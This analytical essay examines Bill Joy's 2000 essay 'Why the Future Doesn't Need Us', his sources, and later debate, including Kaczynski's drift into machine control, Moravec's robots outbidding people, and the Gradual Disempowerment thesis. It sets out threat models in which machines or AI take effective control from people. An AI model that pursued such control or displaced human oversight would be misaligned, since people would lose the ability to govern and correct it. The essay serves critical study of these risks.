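# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000): its argument and its sources

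## The essay and the conversation that prompted it

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) is an essay by the American computer engineer Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers. Wired, a magazine about technology and its culture, ran it as the cover story of its April 2000 issue, which went on sale on 13 March. In roughly 12,000 words, Joy argues that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction, and that scientists and engineers should give up some of the research that leads to it. He gathered much of his material from other people's books and from conversations over about eighteen months, and he quotes at length from several writers with whom he only partly agrees.

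Joy graduated from the University of Michigan in 1975 and went on to graduate school at Berkeley, where he led the design of the university's version of Unix, an operating system for the minicomputers of the day. *Manifest Technology*, a profile of Joy, recounts that Berkeley Unix became the standard system in education and research because anyone could read and improve its code. So many people wanted the system that he never finished his doctorate. In 1982 he left to co-found Sun, where he helped design three families of microprocessors and worked on the Java programming language and on Jini, a system for linking very large numbers of appliances over the Internet. He also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology.

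Joy's career made his warning news. John Markoff (2000) reported it in the New York Times on the day the magazine went on sale, writing that Joy was "breaking ranks" with an industry given to optimism and self-congratulation. Such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, held a more typical view. He told Markoff that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightens them, and that they always believe the next generation of technology is the really different one. Joy had just written a fairly cheerful cover article on the computer industry for Fortune. He told Markoff that the Fortune article dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

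Two days after the essay was published, Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, told the nettime mailing list that it was worth a look because of Joy's credentials, since others had already said the same things. Joy's expertise in software does not obviously extend to molecular biology, and he does not claim that it does. He describes himself as more a computer architect than a scientist, and as a generalist in this debate. His narrower claim, based on a career spent trying to make software reliable, is that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things, and he expects the same of people who design robots.

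### The evening at Telecosm

Joy dates his unease to a day in the autumn of 1998. He and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, were both speakers at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. After their sessions, Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed their discussion from a panel that Joy had missed, along with Kurzweil's talk before it. In Joy's paraphrase, Kurzweil said that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with robots "or something like that". Searle replied that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious.

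Joy had heard such talk before and had always dismissed it as science fiction. He was surprised to hear someone he respected make a strong argument that sentient robots were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil then gave him a partial preprint of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes a future in which people gain near immortality by becoming one with their machines. Reading it made Joy more uneasy, and he "felt sure [Kurzweil] had to be understating the dangers".

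Kurzweil's recollections agree with Joy's about who was in the bar and add that it was at Lake Tahoe, which Joy doesn't mention. In *The 21st Century* (2001), the text of a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil says he had expected his exchanges with Searle to be more controversial than those with Joy. By the time of the talk, three colleagues who worked on nanotechnology were chiding him for having set Joy off. In a panel discussion in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he had made a point of covering them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy had picked up on those scenarios. Joy, however, thought the book played the dangers down. Kurzweil also gets the timing wrong. He says the essay appeared "about eight months later", but it appeared in March 2000, about a year and a half after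 the conversation in autumn 1998.

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, moderated the conference's discussion of Kurzweil's book. His recollection from more than twenty years later, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, confirms the season and the place (he remembers the baseball players Sammy Sosa and Mark McGwire competing for the home-run lead). He mentions neither Joy nor the bar, unsurprisingly, since Joy was not at the session. The discussion also prompted Dembski to write an essay, which he published five months before Joy's. That essay, also titled *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (First Things, 1999), argues that human beings are not machines and that any spirituality a machine could have would be impoverished. It uses Kurzweil's forecast of a computer takeover mainly to introduce this argument. Of the three men who wrote about the event, only Joy was preoccupied afterward with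 what intelligent machines might do to people.

Max More's reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, May 2000), misidentifies one of the speakers. More, a philosopher, led the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He writes that Joy's "apocalyptic thinking" began when Joy overheard Kurzweil talking with Hans Moravec, but Kurzweil was talking with Searle, and Moravec appears in Joy's account only as the author of a book. More also treats "or something like that" as a sign that Joy had failed to understand Kurzweil's writing, although Joy was paraphrasing a conversation in a bar from before he had read the preprint. More complains that Joy shows no sign of having read the people who had devoted themselves to these questions, but Joy discusses two books by Eric Drexler, the best-known writer on nanotechnology, and quotes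 one of them.

### What Joy read, and in what order

The part of Kurzweil's preprint that troubled Joy most was a quoted passage of three long paragraphs on how people might drift into dependence on machines. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over seventeen years, and one bomb had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began giving friends the book so they could read the passage, and watching their reaction when they found out who had written it.

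At around the same time, Joy found *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of the large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots eventually to succeed the human species. Joy tried passages from the book on his friends as well. He then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Thinking this over, Joy remembered Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a novel he had read almost twenty years before. In it, a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, builds a contagious disease that kills selectively. Here Joy adds genetic engineering to robotics as a danger.

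Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, came last, although Joy had known about it for years. He had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and felt calm afterward, reasoning that if the abundance it described was coming, he need not stay up all night solving present problems. He spoke about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989. Physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved to Colorado and turned to Internet software. In the summer of 1999 Brosl Hasslacher, a physicist who had introduced him to chaos theory in the early 1980s, told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy went back to *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

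Joy gives only a few lines to Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics, but much of his argument depends on it. Until 1999 he had thought that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of semiconductor chips, might run out in about 2010. The news led him to expect another thirty years of progress at the same rate or better, and by 2030 machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (A millionfold gain in thirty years is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.) That would be enough computing power for the robots of Kurzweil and Moravec. The news also made Drexler's molecular machines look likely within twenty years. Without it, Joy would have no date for the robots, and nanotechnology would again be the remote prospect that the physicists had described. Only the danger from genetic engineering would be unaffected. Joy heard the news in conversations with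 Hasslacher and other specialists, and none of the essay's fifteen notes gives a source for it.

### The three technologies and the course of the essay

Joy abbreviates genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR. By genetics he means genetic engineering, and under robotics he includes intelligent machines of every kind. He contrasts GNR with NBC, the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Government laboratories developed NBC weapons, largely for military use, and the work required rare materials or large-scale programmes. Companies are developing GNR for profit. Its products could copy themselves, and Joy believes an individual or small group would need only knowledge to misuse them. Biology appears on both lists, so the distinction depends on who could do the damage and with what means, rather than on subject matter alone.

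Joy introduces the danger by recounting the conversation and his reading. He then describes his life, from a solitary childhood with science fiction to his work on Unix and at Sun, partly to show that he is no Luddite, before discussing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in turn. A long passage on the atomic bomb describes physicists who kept working on it after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for doing so. Joy then reports some estimates of the chance of human extinction, rejects both flight into space and defensive shields, and proposes relinquishment, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In the last part he looks for another idea of happiness.

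Joy's remedy makes that search necessary, because he is asking people to forgo knowledge, wealth and perhaps a kind of immortality, and he owes them some reason to think they could live well without these. He finds one in *Fraternités*, by the French author Jacques Attali, whose earlier book had helped inspire Java and Jini. Attali describes a succession of utopias. People first hoped for Eternity, in the company of the gods after death. Some of the Hebrews and Greeks then dreamed of a city where Liberty would flourish. Later thinkers saw that in a market society the liberty of some would mean the alienation of others, and they sought Equality. Attali's fourth utopia is Fraternity, which rests on altruism and which alone, in Joy's summary, ties a person's happiness to the happiness of others. Joy uses these terms in his objection to Kurzweil. He describes near immortality through robotics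 as a technological approach to Eternity, and he doubts that Eternity is the utopia most worth having.

Joy takes from the Dalai Lama's *Ethics for the New Millennium* an ethic of love and compassion, with a stronger sense of universal responsibility, and the claim that neither growing wealth nor the power that knowledge brings makes people happy. He adds a Greek definition of happiness as the exercise of one's vital powers in a life that gives them scope. He concludes that people will need challenges that exercise these powers, and will have to find outlets for their creative energy other than perpetual economic growth.

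This is the weakest reasoning in the essay. Joy refers to "strong evidence" about what makes people happy but cites none, and his advice suits people who already have enough. As More pointed out, many of the world's six billion people desperately needed the material and medical benefits of these technologies, and they "will not read the Dalai Lama and go along with your master plan". Joy's passages on happiness don't answer this objection. But they concern only how much people would lose through relinquishment, and a reader unpersuaded by Attali's utopias still has to decide whether the danger is real.

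Reason's *Joy, to the World* dismissed the essay as the "childish manifesto" of a "techno-celebrity". By Kurzweil's count, it had prompted about ten thousand articles by 2002. On 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put Joy on a panel at Stanford with Kurzweil, Moravec and others, before an audience of 700 to 800. According to an eyewitness report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy renounced all software and hardware development, but conceded less than half an hour later that completely unrestricted research was probably naive.

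Joy left Sun in September 2003. In Spencer Reiss's Wired interview that December, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy said that he stood by everything he had written, but that the title was Wired's and not his. The title fits only part of the argument. The Kaczynski and Moravec passages are about a future that doesn't need people, but the danger of an engineered plague doesn't depend on whether people are needed. Joy had also written two manuscripts of a book to follow the essay. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought was no longer necessary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He was holding back the second because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions.

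Joy's one complaint about his readers was that those who found the essay on the Web could not easily tell when he was speaking and when he was quoting someone else, "the Unabomber, for instance". Joy caused some of this confusion himself by printing the whole Kaczynski passage before naming its author, as Kurzweil had done. Anyone who sees only an excerpt, or a copy that has lost its indentation, can easily take the words for Joy's.

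## Machines that displace people: Kaczynski, Moravec, Hillis and Kurzweil

Joy bases his fear of robots on three forecasts by other people, which he presents almost as one. Kaczynski expected people to become dependent on machines, or on the few who control them. Moravec expected robots to outbid people for the necessities of life. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, so humans would no longer be a separate side that could lose. The forecasts rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

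### Kaczynski's two cases

The long passage that Joy found in Kurzweil's book reproduces, with a few trivial changes of wording, paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto that The Washington Post (1995) printed in the hope of ending Kaczynski's bombings. Kaczynski begins by assuming that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, so machines do all the work. People might then let the machines make their own decisions, or they might keep control.

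If the machines decide, Kaczynski expects neither a deliberate handover of power nor a seizure of it. People drift into dependence:

1. Society's problems grow more complex while machines grow more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of the decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
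4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide", and the machines are in effective control.

Kaczynski's argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone acting foolishly at any step. However, it does not show that people would die out. Kaczynski says that no one can guess how such machines would behave, so he concludes only that people would be at their mercy. If the machines' decisions kept bringing better results, people might live well under them, though they would have lost the power to choose otherwise.

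If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski writes, the average man will control his own car or personal computer, and a tiny elite will control the large systems, "just as it is today". But the elite will have better techniques for controlling the masses and will no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the dissatisfied, leaving people with "the status of domestic animals". Kaczynski assumes, without arguing for it, that the majority has no source of power except its labour.

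Joy prints the passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", but the manifesto's own heading is "The Future", and the paragraphs around the excerpt change its meaning. Paragraph 171, just before it, introduces the scenarios as what would follow if industrial society survived and worked smoothly. In paragraph 175 Kaczynski supposes that artificial intelligence fails. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, a surplus of less able workers grows, and those with jobs have to become ever more specialised and docile. In paragraph 176 he imagines people keeping busy by shining each other's shoes. In paragraph 179 he concludes, "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." Intelligent machines were only one of several bad futures that Kaczynski used to justify destroying industrial society. Someone who reads only the three paragraphs in Joy's essay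 would take him for a forecaster of AI and would not learn that he expected much the same misery without it.

Joy had more reason than most to reject the passage. Kaczynski had maimed Joy's friend Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. In a note he agrees with Gelernter, who would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto. He nevertheless holds that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument", and he is right, since the soundness of its four steps doesn't depend on who wrote them. Kaczynski's side later made use of Joy's fairness by reprinting, in the front matter of Kaczynski's book *Technological Slavery*, Joy's sentence about showing the quotation to friends.

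Joy's interpretation of the passage is less convincing. He treats it as a case of unintended consequences, like bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics or mosquitoes to DDT. People noticed the resistance because the antibiotics and DDT stopped working. But in Kaczynski's scenario, people drift into dependence on machines that keep doing what they ask, so they see no failure that would prompt them to stop.

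### Moravec's competition

In a passage Joy quotes from *Robot*, Moravec argues that in a completely free market, superior robots would affect people as North American placental mammals affected South American marsupials. By his account, South America was once an island continent of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

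Moravec's natural history is too simple. Marshall's *Land Mammals and the Great American Interchange* dates the land bridge to about three million years ago and describes an "intermingling" of the two faunas. Some southern animals did well, including the ancestors of North America's opossum, a marsupial. But the animals are only an analogy, and Moravec's mechanism is economic. Even without intending harm, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could afford.

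Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose 100 people and a group of robot firms share a fixed supply of 1,000 units of energy a year. Each person needs five units to live and has $100 to spend. If the people and the firms spend their whole budgets on energy, the price of a unit is their total spending divided by 1,000.

| Robot firms' spending | Price of a unit | Units each person can buy | Tax on firms that restores five units each | Share of people's income that comes from the tax |
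|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20 | 5 | none | none |
| $30,000 | $40 | 2.5 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $90,000 | $100 | 1 | $40,000 | 80% |

In the second row, people have as much money as before and nobody has taken anything from them, yet they can afford only half of what they need. A tax on the firms solves the problem, and in this example the rate never has to exceed one half. But people eventually live almost entirely on the tax, so their survival depends on the government continuing to collect it. The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes a fixed supply of energy, when robots would also find more energy and use it better.

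Moravec calls taxation "breathing room" and thinks it could support people in high style, perhaps for a long time. He had worked out the details six years before *Robot*, in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). He expected money to pile up in the automated industries, because robots don't buy haircuts or meals. In the extreme case, these industries would fill warehouses with essential goods that people could not afford. The owners would still collect dividends, like feudal lords, but he did not believe that a majority with free time and the vote would tolerate this. Voters would tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions, with the retirement age falling gradually "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and legislators would build the law into the companies' software.

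Two years before the manifesto appeared, Moravec gave a good answer to Kaczynski's second case, which is that people whose work is worthless can still vote. But he also expected the companies to model human psychology so well that they would manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". This weakens his answer, because those customers are also the voters who are supposed to keep the companies under control.

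Joy calls Moravec's passage "a textbook dystopia", but Moravec did not regret the prospect. In 1993 he wrote of machines as humanity's "worthy successor", and in *Robot* (1999) he called them "children of our minds". In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He and Joy agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is a loss. His forecast is useful to Joy because he had no wish to frighten anyone. However, his comparison with children is hard to square with his own economics, in which humans starve because robots outbid them for food.

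### Merging with the machines

Over dinner, Hillis told Joy that people would get used to gradual change. He was responding only to Kurzweil's scenario. His reply surprised Joy, since Hillis had started a foundation to build a 10,000-year clock as a protest against society's short attention span. But Joy had also seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's book as saying, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it".

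Hillis may well have been right, but his answer predicts how people will feel, and people can get used to a change that harms them. Kaczynski's drift works this way. In paragraph 177, which the excerpt leaves out, Kaczynski applied the point to the body. He wrote that once people begin modifying organisms through genetic engineering, they have no reason to stop at any particular point and will probably continue until they have utterly transformed the human race.

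In Kurzweil's account, people achieve near immortality by gradually replacing themselves with robotic technology and finally downloading their consciousness into it. Joy answers that a robotic existence would probably not be human "in any sense that we understand", and that the robots "would in no sense be our children", which contradicts Moravec. He gives no argument for either claim. In his Extropy Institute reply, Max More fairly called Joy's comments on losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand".

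Joy could have built his argument on Searle's objection, made in the hotel bar, that robots could not be conscious. But the objection doesn't weaken Kaczynski's forecast, which requires machines that make better decisions than people, or Moravec's, which requires companies that can pay more for energy than people can. Both could happen without any machine being conscious. Kurzweil's promise does depend on consciousness. If Searle is right, a person who downloads himself dies and leaves behind a machine that behaves as he did. Moravec's consolation would also fail, because our successors would have no inner life.

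Even if Searle is wrong and a copy of a person could be conscious, it might not be the same person. In his 1993 proposals, Moravec would let people turn themselves into robots only if they left Earth for good, but he thought voters might allow one copy of each person to stay, modified to prefer staying. It would then be hard to say whether the one who left or the one who stayed was the person who wanted to live forever.

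More's chief argument for merger is that it avoids "an us-versus-them situation", because the machines would become part of the people who absorbed each advance as it came. (He also complains that Joy never discusses this scenario, but Joy does, briefly.) More's argument works for the people who merge. Anyone who refused, or could not pay, would have to compete with enhanced people as well as robots, and would face the same rising prices. Moravec expected "very ugly confrontations" when ordinary people discovered others who had secretly converted themselves, and he meant his rule about leaving Earth to prevent such confrontations. Joy has a related worry that genetic engineering could divide humanity into separate and unequal species, and so threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests.

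### Joy's date of 2030

Joy thought an intelligent robot would be possible by 2030 because he expected computing power to grow a millionfold. Moravec used the same factor in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000), where he judged the PCs of 1999 "a millionfold too weak" to do the work of a human brain and thought the gap would close in two or three decades. He had originally estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by working out what the retina would require, about a billion calculations a second, and scaling up.

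Moravec knew that computing power alone does not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come from robotics, in roughly the order in which animals evolved. His 1993 timetable predicts robots with the brainpower of reptiles in the 2000s, mammals in the 2010s and primates in the 2020s, followed by human-level reasoning in the 2030s. Joy says little about software except that what he had worked on was fragile and showed no sign of thinking.

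Joy's date has held up better than his reasons for it. He based it on molecular electronics, which did not replace silicon, and manufacturers still make chips by lithography. The growth in power came largely from specialised chips working in parallel. One such chip can perform around a quadrillion simple, low-precision operations a second, very roughly a million times as many as a PC of 2000. Developers used these chips to train neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing, so AI became capable of fluent language and reasoning before robots could do ordinary housework. In late 2026 AI agents write large programs and prove new theorems, but no system yet meets Kaczynski's opening assumption that machines can do everything better than people.

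Moravec expected robots to start in factories and warehouses, but Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, observes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals. He also points out that a handful of very large companies control the leading research. This is closer to Kaczynski's second case, in which ordinary people have private machines and an elite has the large systems, than to Moravec's cheap household robots. The resemblance is incomplete, since some companies, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, have released models that others can run themselves.

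### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski described the drift into dependence on machines in a single paragraph, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea at full length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A more important reason, in their view, is that none of these systems can run without people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep their followers alive and productive to survive. If AI takes over the work, all these systems will depend less on people, and nobody knows how they would then behave.

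In Kaczynski's version, people delegate decisions to machines because the results are better, so presumably they could stop early if they disliked where this was leading. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes stopping hard, because a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Those who hold back lose their influence over what happens next. Society as a whole can move away from what people want even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seeks power.

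The paper also revives Moravec's idea that machines would compete with people for resources. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in a booming economy. Moravec relied on taxes to support people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government funded by AI profits no longer needs its citizens. They compare it with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore the people they govern. Moravec had used the oil states as an encouraging example, since Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had made most of their citizens comfortable within a generation. The two accounts are compatible, because people can be comfortable and still have little say, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet even their basic needs, or they live like cattle on an industrial farm, an image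 close to Kaczynski's domestic animals.

A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI does what its owners want, the income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings. Its author cannot see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the AI companies, would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that obedient AI is a tenth as likely to disempower all humans as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people want is to occur. Of Kaczynski's two scenarios, he thinks control by an elite is more likely than a gradual drift into dependence on machines.

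One of the paper's authors replied in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that formal power need not remain real power. British officials still collect customs in the King's name, but kings could once spend the money, and the King now has very little say in the matter. Another commenter objected that this change was not simply gradual, since Charles I was beheaded and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it. The example therefore supports a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one. A harder point to answer in the exchange is that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn wages, but people who live entirely on capital or a pension may have nothing to fall back on. Even if the post is right about the elite, most people would be in the second group.

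Jedlička has a different objection, which also applies to Kaczynski's drift. He argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood's writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects worse conflict as more people lose their livelihoods, possibly between a bloc that depends on the AI industry and a movement that wants to stop it.

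He is right that a forecast of drift can provoke the resistance that prevents it. Kaczynski hoped it would, and wrote in paragraph 180 that technological progress could be stopped. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect even less from people who resist AI. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and governments fear revolts because soldiers might refuse to put them down. AI that can replace both workers and soldiers would weaken both threats, so resistance has its best chance before that replacement is far advanced.

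## Self-replication and knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Besides displacement by machines, Joy's essay warns of what he calls knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD), which would require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities, and which self-replication would amplify. Displacement would take decades and involve whole economies, whereas KMD could begin with one person in one laboratory. It differs from the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons of the twentieth century in four ways.

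| | NBC weapons | GNR technologies, as Joy expected them |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Rare and, for nuclear weapons, "effectively unavailable" | Nothing rare |
| Facilities | Large programmes | No large facilities |
| Who can act | States | Individuals and small groups |
| Who develops the technology | Government laboratories, largely for military use | Companies, for profit |

The contrast with knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) is sharpest for nuclear weapons, whose makers needed closely guarded information as well as rare materials. Joy says only that biological and chemical programmes "tended" to be large. Biological weapons had some of the features of KMD long before 2000, because germs copy themselves and need no rare ore. Joy expected the number of people who could make biological weapons to grow.

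Joy writes that knowledge alone will enable the "use" of these technologies, but using them may be much easier than making them. Someone who owns a machine that can build anything needs only instructions, while someone who has to build the machine first needs much more. This difference matters a great deal in biology and nanotechnology, but it hardly matters in software, where Joy spent his career, because anyone with an ordinary computer can write a destructive program.

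### The argument

Joy spreads his reasoning over several pages. Put in order, it runs:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a small release can do enormous damage.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to make them.
3. Some of the people who have the knowledge will want to do harm, and others will make mistakes.
4. One person or one accident could therefore cause destruction without limit.

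Joy says little about motive. He remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, and he warns of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". But his argument doesn't require people to become any worse. If one capable person in a million would release a plague in any given year, the chance of a release is about 0.1 per cent a year with 1,000 capable people and about 63 per cent with a million. These numbers are invented, and they assume that people act independently and that every attempt succeeds, but they show why the risk depends so heavily on how many people knowledge alone would equip.

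### One bomb and one replicator

Joy observes that a bomb explodes only once, "but one bot can become many". Drexler had worked through the arithmetic in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage reprinted by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He imagined an assembler of about a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second, and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly as fast as a bacterium. Each copy also builds copies, so the number of machines doubles every round. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there would be 2³⁶ machines, over 68 billion. In less than a day, they would together weigh a ton.

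The calculation assumes that every copy works, that materials and energy are unlimited, and that nothing destroys or obstructs the machines. Drexler set his example in a bottle of chemicals, which would run out long before the numbers became alarming. The damage a replicator can do is limited by its supply of materials and energy, and the three technologies differ greatly in what they need. Gray goo would feed on the biosphere, while robots would need metal, chips and power.

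Doubling alone supports Joy's warning of catastrophe, but not of extinction, because a plague starts to run out of people to infect well before it has reached everyone. If each patient infected two others, 33 rounds of doubling would exceed the world's population. But as the disease spreads, patients meet more people who have already had it. In the simplest textbook model, such an epidemic dies out after infecting about 80 per cent of people, even if nobody does anything to stop it.

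### Where Joy found the three dangers

Joy's source for genetic engineering is Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. He mentions other worries about altered crops, but says his own narrower concern is that the technology gives the power to create a "White Plague", whether "militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act". The avenger in the novel is a professional molecular biologist, so the story illustrates what one expert might do and is not evidence that an amateur could do the same.

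On nanotechnology, Joy quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists call this the gray goo problem. The machines need not be gray or gooey; Drexler chose the name to show that something can outcompete other life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass. Joy goes further than Drexler, claiming that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones, and that an attacker could aim them at one region or genetic group and so survive. He also says that gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

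Readers have credited that last remark to Drexler, but it is Joy's. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) appears to add Joy's sentence to the end of a long quotation from Drexler. Drexler wrote that we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers, and Joy added that one simple accident might be enough.

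His argument about robots is the weakest. Once an intelligent robot exists, he writes, it is "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He supports this with Moravec's forecast, the Borg of *Star Trek* and a line from the historian George Dyson, who suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. The step is very small for a program but large for a physical robot, which would have to reproduce the mines and chip factories behind it as well as its own body. Joy thought replication on computer networks could at worst take down a network, because he pictured intelligence inside robots. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are software, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can copy one.

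Joy also raises the possibility that self-replication is a more basic property of matter than scientists had assumed, which might make it difficult or impossible to contain. He relies on a 1996 note in Nature by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own formation. Kauffman thought it might point to many kinds of self-reproducing molecules besides those that copy themselves as DNA does. In the experiment, however, chemists supplied the two halves of the peptide ready-made, and the peptide only helped join them. The finding is evidence against the view that only DNA-based life can replicate, but it does not show that replication is harder to control, since this peptide stops replicating when chemists stop supplying the halves.

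### The odds of extinction

Joy cites two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 per cent. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but admitted that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy notes that neither estimate includes disasters that fall short of extinction.

Both numbers are personal judgements. Leslie's covers many possible dangers, not just GNR. Later writers usually report it as a risk over five centuries, but Joy omits the period. Spread evenly, the risk would be about 7 per cent a century, which is much less alarming in an essay about the next few decades. Joy reports no calculation behind Kurzweil's number.

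Joy says in a note that Leslie's figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Carter held that we should be reluctant to believe we are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If each of us is equally likely to be any human who ever lives, we are a thousand times more likely to be at about the 100-billionth place if the total is 200 billion. Someone who had given early extinction a 1 per cent chance should then raise it to about 91 per cent. Philosophers dispute whether we may treat ourselves as a random draw in this way. As Joy correctly notes, the argument only revises estimates that people already have, so it can't be used to work out how dangerous an engineered plague is.

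### The steps that Joy skips

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote one of the earliest replies, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accuse Joy of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as futurologists do when they treat every step after the first as trivial. They call three of his steps extremely large: from genetic engineering to a white plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from replicating peptides to a robot species. The criticism of the first two is fair, but Joy doesn't actually take the third, because he uses the peptides only to make a general point about replication.

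Brown and Duguid also think Joy looks at technology in isolation from society. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, and pessimists expected an apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". By 2000 something similar was happening to genetically modified crops. Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and the industry faced consumer boycotts. Brown and Duguid compare Joy with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings helped prevent what they predicted.

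Reactors and crops are poor tests of KMD, though. A reactor is expensive and impossible to hide, and a seed company needs customers, so the public can stop both. Boycotts have no effect on a person who works in secret and has nothing to sell. Brown and Duguid's point is strongest for the companies that supply such a person with equipment and materials, since social pressure can still influence them. Their complaint that Joy thought little about how to respond to his own alarm is mistaken, because he devotes much of the essay to relinquishment.

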